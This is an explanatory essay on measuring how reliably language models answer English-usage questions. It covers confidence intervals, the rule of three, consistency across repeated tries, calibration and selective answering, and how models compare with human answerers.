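GPT-3's scores in the ELQA study followed a milder version of the second pattern. In Behzad and colleagues' plot of the scores for all 75 questions, GPT-3 and the low-rated posted answers had about the same number of high scores. But the posted answers' scores clustered towards the top of the scale, while GPT-3's were more spread out and included more moderately bad ones.

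Those bad answers showed some pattern. GPT-3 sometimes had trouble when a question depended on the details of a particular example. One user asked whether a third trip to the supermarket is the "second time returning there" or the third. GPT-3 chose the third, which is wrong because the first trip isn't a return. Another user asked for the opposite of "digitally" and explained that "analogously" means something else, but GPT-3 still suggested "analogously".

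Behzad and colleagues suspected that models struggle most when a question has no straightforward solution, as in the second case. A teacher could use that as a warning sign, but a learner usually can't recognize such a question without already knowing the answer.

### The margin of error on 75 questions

GPT-3 came first or tied for first on correctness in 68 of 150 sets of ratings, or 45%. A different set of questions would have given a different figure. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of independent observations. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed share. With p = 0.453 and n = 150, the interval runs from about 37% to 53%.

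That interval is too narrow because the 150 judgments weren't independent. Two raters scored the same answers to each question, and if one thought GPT-3's was the best, the other probably did too. If the raters had always agreed, the second would have added no information, so n would be 75 and the interval would run from about 34% to 57%. The right width is somewhere between the two. For instance, if the correlation between the raters was 0.5, their 150 judgments were equivalent to 150 / 1.5 = 100 independent ones, which gives an interval of 36% to 55%.

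This correction grows as researchers collect more answers or judgments per question. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites a finding that the correct standard error can be more than three times the one researchers typically report. With two judgments per question, the ratio is at most √2 (about 1.4).

How often GPT-3 came last is more relevant to reliability. It came last in 30 of the 150 sets, or 20%, and with n = 75 the interval is 11% to 29%. Last place doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer, since all five answers to a question may be good. From this study, a learner can't know whether she would get the worst of the five answers one time in nine or more than one time in four.

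All of these intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which lets researchers treat an average as following a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against doing this with fewer than a few hundred data points. The approximation causes little error when the share is near 45%, but large errors near 0% or 100%, where a reliable system's scores should be. If a model made no mistakes on 75 questions, the formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0% for its error rate. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) describes two other common methods whose intervals collapse in the same way.

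### What a clean record shows

A clean record needs a different calculation. If each answer has a probability p of being wrong, n independent answers will all be right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation 3/n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 75 clean answers, the rule gives 4%, and the exact formula gives 3.9%. *Scoring What Matters* uses a stricter, two-sided version with 0.025 in place of 0.05, which gives 4.8%.

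So a model could get all 75 questions right and still have an underlying error rate of one in 25. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 answers without an error, and for 0.1% about 3,000. That is far more than most studies with human judges can collect. GPT-3's answers in the ELQA study were far from error-free, so the rule doesn't apply to them, but it does limit what a similar study could show about a much better model.

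Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first asking how thoroughly the researchers checked for them. The same question applies to people who judge answers. In Kabir and colleagues' study, programmers failed to recognize 39% of ChatGPT's wrong answers. If judges who miss errors at that rate find none in 75 answers, the 4% limit covers only the errors they would have noticed, and the limit for all errors is 0.04 / 0.61, or about 6.6%.

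The questions also have to be independent of one another and of the kind users will ask. Seventy-five variations on a question about one preposition are closer to one question than to seventy-five. Correct answers about prepositions don't show that the model rarely invents word origins.

### Asking the same question again

The ELQA raters saw one answer from each system to each question. If a model's output is partly random, the next user to ask the same question may get a different answer.

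Two models can both be right 90% of the time but differ in reliability. One might always fail the same 10 questions out of 100, while the other has a 10% chance of failing any question on each attempt. If researchers ask every question four times, the first model will be right all four times on 90% of questions, and the second on only about 66% (0.9⁴). Users can learn which questions the first model fails and avoid them. They can't do this with the second, but they may notice an error by asking again, since its answers will often disagree.

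Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw this distinction for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools. They run each task several times, compute its success rate p̂, and score its consistency as (2p̂ − 1)². The score is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so consistency is useful only alongside accuracy. The first imaginary model would score 1 and the second about 0.64.

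Researchers can also reword the question without changing its meaning. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that when a question about values is paraphrased, people give the same answer about 85% of the time. Of the nine models it tested, eight did so 100% of the time and one about 90%. This shows that a model can be more consistent than a person, but not that the models were right more often, because questions about values have no answer key.

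### GPT-3's contradictory answers

In January 2022 the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" In March he asked twice more and got the same sensible warning both times.

Other answers changed overnight. When Smith asked on 18 March whether he should grade students with random numbers, GPT-3 repeatedly replied that there was no definitive answer. On 19 March it repeatedly replied that he should not. Smith had read that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, and he concluded that they were fixing bad answers by hand after he asked the questions.

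The statistician Andrew Gelman shared this theory with his readers, and several objected. Some thought randomness alone could explain the changes. One reader asked GPT-3 several times whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, and got several answers, including that either would do. Gelman asked repeatedly whether tying his shoelaces together would help him jump higher. He mostly got versions of "no", but one answer said it might help. Smith had got the same noncommittal answer to that question three times in a row.

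Randomness didn't explain Smith's main observation, because his answers hadn't varied within each day. Another reader found a better explanation in the two versions of the model that OpenAI offered. With the temperature at 0, the older version, text-davinci-001, gave answers much like Smith's from 18 March, and the newer one, text-davinci-002, gave answers much like those from 19 March. Smith had probably switched models without noticing. OpenAI told a reporter that it didn't hire people to edit generated answers, and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken.

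The four answers Smith got about the stairs are still good evidence that GPT-3 could contradict itself. But a test of consistency has to keep the model version and settings fixed, and Smith didn't do that when he compared answers from different days. Three identical answers are also weak evidence of consistency. If a model departs from its usual answer 30% of the time, three tries will all give the usual answer about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%).

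### Humanity's First Exam

The best recent evidence about consistency comes from Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four tries, or 16 correct answers in all.

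The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Under the stricter rule, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest model got credit for only 18.6% of families, although it could solve nearly all of them when one success was enough.

The leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single answers right. If each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would have passed 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a small number of families. It was more like the imaginary model with fixed weak spots, which is better than one with randomly scattered errors if users can find those spots.

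Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these mistakes than with text. The drop from about 97% to 86% therefore can't be applied directly to written questions about English.

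Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. A failure on the question also had to look absurd. A random sample of easy questions would probably have given higher scores, so the result isn't an everyday failure rate either.

Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt at these questions, below the best models' single-try scores. That figure can't be compared with the 85.8%, because a person who had to get 16 answers in a row right would also score lower.

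### Withholding doubtful answers

An unreliable model can still be useful if its stated confidence helps users tell which answers to doubt. That confidence should be calibrated, so that the model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. It should also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that gives 74% confidence to every answer and is right 74% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

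A model's probability estimates can also be too high on average but still rank problems usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Answering "50%" every time would have given a better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 or 0). Yet the model settled three of the nine conjectures to which it gave at least 80%, and only two of the 42 to which it gave less than 60%.

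In selective answering, the system shows an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and we rank its answers from most to least confident. The model gets 38 of the first 40 right, 24 of the next 30, and 12 of the last 30.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
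| All 100 | 74 | 26 | 74% | 0 |
| Most confident 70 | 62 | 8 | 89% | 12 |
| Most confident 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% | 36 |

If the model skips the 30 questions out of 100 that it is least confident about, it gives 18 fewer wrong answers and 12 fewer right ones, which seems worthwhile for a learner. Cutting down to 40 questions removes only six more wrong answers, but 24 more right ones. If the model's confidence had been unrelated to correctness, its accuracy would have stayed near 74% however few questions it answered.

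Behzad and colleagues hoped for a system like this when they called for research on estimating confidence. It was hard to build in GPT-3's time. In its description of GPT-3, OpenAI warned that the model was "not necessarily well-calibrated in its predictions on novel inputs". An obvious measure of confidence is the probability the model gave to its answer, but this falls as the answer gets longer. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.6%. Researchers can correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which brings the figure back to 95%. The corrected figure still measures how predictable the wording is, and a fluent false explanation can be very predictable.

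Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, worked with two older families of models, OPT and GPT-2. In one of their examples, a small OPT model is asked which vitamin helps regulate blood clotting and answers vitamin C instead of vitamin K. They had each model answer training questions, labeled its answers right or wrong, and trained it to predict the label. On CoQA, which has questions about short passages, a randomly chosen right answer then got a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the best earlier method.

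That method would be harder to use for questions about English. The researchers labeled an answer as right if it was similar enough to a reference answer, which works for short answers such as "vitamin K". For explanations of grammar, someone who knows the subject would have to label thousands of answers by hand.

Newer models do better, at least where the answers are easy to check. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) tested 12 small and medium-sized models in a system that answers from retrieved documents. Average accuracy was 88.8% on the 80% of predictions with the highest confidence and 94.3% on the top half. The best model reached 96.7% and 99.4%. A separate part of the system estimated the confidence, so these results give little evidence about whether a model can judge its own answers.

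*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models how confident they were in their answers to 200 questions. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, but with only one tester, the comparison with people is weak. Several models did worse than a calibrated guesser despite reasonable accuracy, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. A buyer who picks the most accurate model may therefore get less reliable warnings about its mistakes.

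A threshold that works well for one set of questions may not work for another. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a separate program that decides whether to show a model's answer. On TriviaQA, the program let through more answers than a calibrated confidence threshold, with a lower error rate, but the paper distinguishes this from reliable abstention across datasets. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that the same threshold lets through more requests in English than in other languages. People learning English often ask in their own language, so a threshold tested in English might hide many good answers from them.

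*I-CALM* (2026) cites an argument that right-or-wrong grading discourages models from declining to answer. Preference tests may do the same, because raters will usually prefer a confident paragraph to "I'm not sure."

### Why matching a person's average isn't enough to replace them

Behzad and colleagues advised against releasing a question-answering system for learners until it is about as reliable as the existing non-automated alternatives. This standard is sensible and doesn't require perfection. Two of the researchers checked 250 question-answer pairs from the smaller ELQA corpus and found about 92% of the posted answers acceptable, although these came from pages with at least one well-liked answer.

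A model that is right 92% of the time still wouldn't be equivalent to many teachers who are each right 92% of the time, because its users may all get the same wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 learners ask the same question. If each asks a different teacher, about 80 get a wrong answer, and they can find out by comparing notes. If they all ask one model that always gives the same answer, there is an 8% chance that all 1,000 are misled, and otherwise none are. The expected number misled is 80 in both cases, but learners who all got the same wrong answer can't discover the error by comparing notes.

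One advantage of shared errors is that if someone notices and reports one, the company may be able to correct it for everyone, which nobody can do for 80 separate teachers.

A model's errors may also be harder to notice. GPT-3's answer about "All that glitters is not gold" was polished but wrong. The low-rated posted answer was short and clumsy, but it correctly treated "all" as singular. The ELQA raters sometimes preferred the structure of GPT-3's answers because it sounded authoritative and teacher-like, while some people's answers were conversational or full of long quotations.

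An average rating also hides how much harm each mistake does. A wrong preposition does little harm, but confusing vitamin C with vitamin K could lead someone to take the wrong supplement. Two answers can both deserve a 1 for correctness even if one is far more harmful. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still get a good average.

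A question site also offers competing answers. In the larger ELQA corpus, questions averaged about 2.1 answers on the learners' site and 3.2 on the other. A fair comparison would therefore set a model's answer against the whole page, including comments, which no study of average ratings does.

However, 9% of the questions on the two English sites had no answer at all in December 2021, and people may have to wait for the answers they do get. For learners whose questions went unanswered, a mostly correct GPT-3 answer with a clear warning might well have been better than nothing. This is a reason to use a model alongside the site, where someone can still correct its answers.

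### What each kind of study can support

The table assumes that the researchers carried out each kind of study well.

| Design | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The model gave an accepted answer to this share of these questions. | It can explain its answers, or will do as well on other questions. |
| Blind rating | Judges found its answers about as correct, on average, as a particular set of human answers. | Its worst answers are no worse than the human ones. |
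| Preference | Judges chose its answer over a particular human answer this often. | The answers they chose were accurate. |
| Votes | Readers liked one answer much better than another on the same page. | The answer with more votes is correct. |
| Repeated tries, with an answer key | The model answers these questions correctly every time, or this share of the time. | It will be as consistent on other kinds of question, or after an update. |
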